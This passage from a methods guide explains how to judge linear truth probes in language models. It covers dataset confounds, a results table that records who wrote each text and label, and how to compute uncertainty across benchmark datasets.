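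In the reverse pattern, a probe scores low on self-constructed data and high on benchmarks. The benchmark scores may be the misleading ones, even though outsiders made the benchmarks, because researchers often build a dataset specifically to remove a confound that the benchmarks contain. Devbunova's rewritten user requests removed benchmark format as a confound, and in that case the self-constructed data was the better test. In other cases the new dataset may be flawed, for example because a language model wrote unnatural texts or assigned wrong labels. Researchers should check a sample of the labels by hand before deciding which scores to trust.

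A model may have the concept even if scores are low on both groups. If the ceilings are high, the information is probably there and the training data was unsuitable. If they are low, the information may be absent, a linear probe may be unable to detect it, or the labels may be unreliable. A more flexible probe, with the usual control for memorization, can test whether the linear probe was the problem. Asking the model directly also helps, since a model that answers correctly must have the information in some form.

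### A results table that names the makers

Readers can tell these explanations apart only if the results table includes the necessary information. The table below adds detail to the invented comparison of A and B, which are now two truth probes. The text-only baseline uses the same training texts as the probes.

| Dataset (items) | Who wrote the text | Who set the labels | Used in development | Text-only baseline | Ceiling | A | B |
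|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers (200) | Authors, from a template | Public database | Yes | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Rivers, negated (200) | Authors, from a template | Public database | Yes | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Elements (200) | Authors, from a template | Public database | Yes | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Elements, negated (200) | Authors, from a template | Public database | No | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
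| Prices (200) | Language model, for the authors | Same language model | No | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Prices, negated (200) | Language model, for the authors | Same language model | No | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| **Self-constructed, average** | | | | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Quiz answers (2,000) | Quiz websites | Quiz websites | No | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Public claims (2,000) | Earlier study | Human raters | No | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
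| **Established, average** | | | | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Text and labels need separate columns because different people may have supplied them, as in the high-stakes study. The development column shows which scores the authors could have improved by adjusting their settings. The baseline shows that B does no better than a text-only classifier on either price dataset, a problem that the group average hides. A table like this has no row for the average of all eight datasets.

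### Uncertainty over datasets

Most error bars cover fewer sources of variation than readers assume. The error bars in McKenzie and colleagues' paper mostly show how much the results vary when the same probe is trained three times from different random starting points. Resampling the test items shows how much a score might change with other items from the same dataset. Neither method shows how the probe would do on a new dataset.

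On the established datasets, B leads A by 0.14 for quiz answers and 0.10 for public claims, an average of 0.12. Each dataset has 2,000 items, half of them true, and the 95 per cent interval for the average lead is roughly 0.10 to 0.14 when only uncertainty from the items is counted, so B is clearly better on these two benchmarks.

For new benchmarks of a similar kind, the calculation should use one lead per dataset. If s is the standard deviation of the leads and k the number of datasets, the standard error of the average is

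s / √k

Here s is 0.028 and k is 2, so the standard error is 0.02. Two values give a very poor estimate of s, and the usual correction, Student's t, makes the 95 per cent interval extend 12.7 standard errors to each side, from −0.13 to 0.37. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that B would win on a third, even though their results agree closely. If each method were equally likely to win on any benchmark, B would still win on both about one time in four. With six benchmarks, the chance of B winning on all of them would be one in 64.

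Comparing the two methods dataset by dataset is better than calculating a separate interval for each method. Hard datasets lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other on each dataset removes much of that shared variation.

Datasets built from the same material should count as one. In the invented suite, averaging A's leads within rivers, elements and prices gives 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, so k is 3 rather than 6. The interval for A's average lead is then about 0.075 to 0.125, so A's advantage on this kind of data is fairly secure. The correction can matter much more in other cases. For example, counting the curated datasets of Marks and Tegmark as three sources instead of eight datasets makes an interval for their average about three times as wide for the same standard deviation.

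Researchers can also use a two-stage bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole datasets with replacement and then drawing items within each. This handles unequal dataset sizes well, but it needs more than a few datasets. With only two, half of the draws contain the same dataset twice, and the confidence interval is too narrow.

All these calculations treat the datasets as a random sample from a larger collection. But researchers choose benchmarks because they are well known, easy to obtain or likely to show an effect, so even an interval over datasets is probably too narrow. With only two or three datasets in a group, it is more informative to report every score and check whether the conclusion holds when each dataset is left out in turn.
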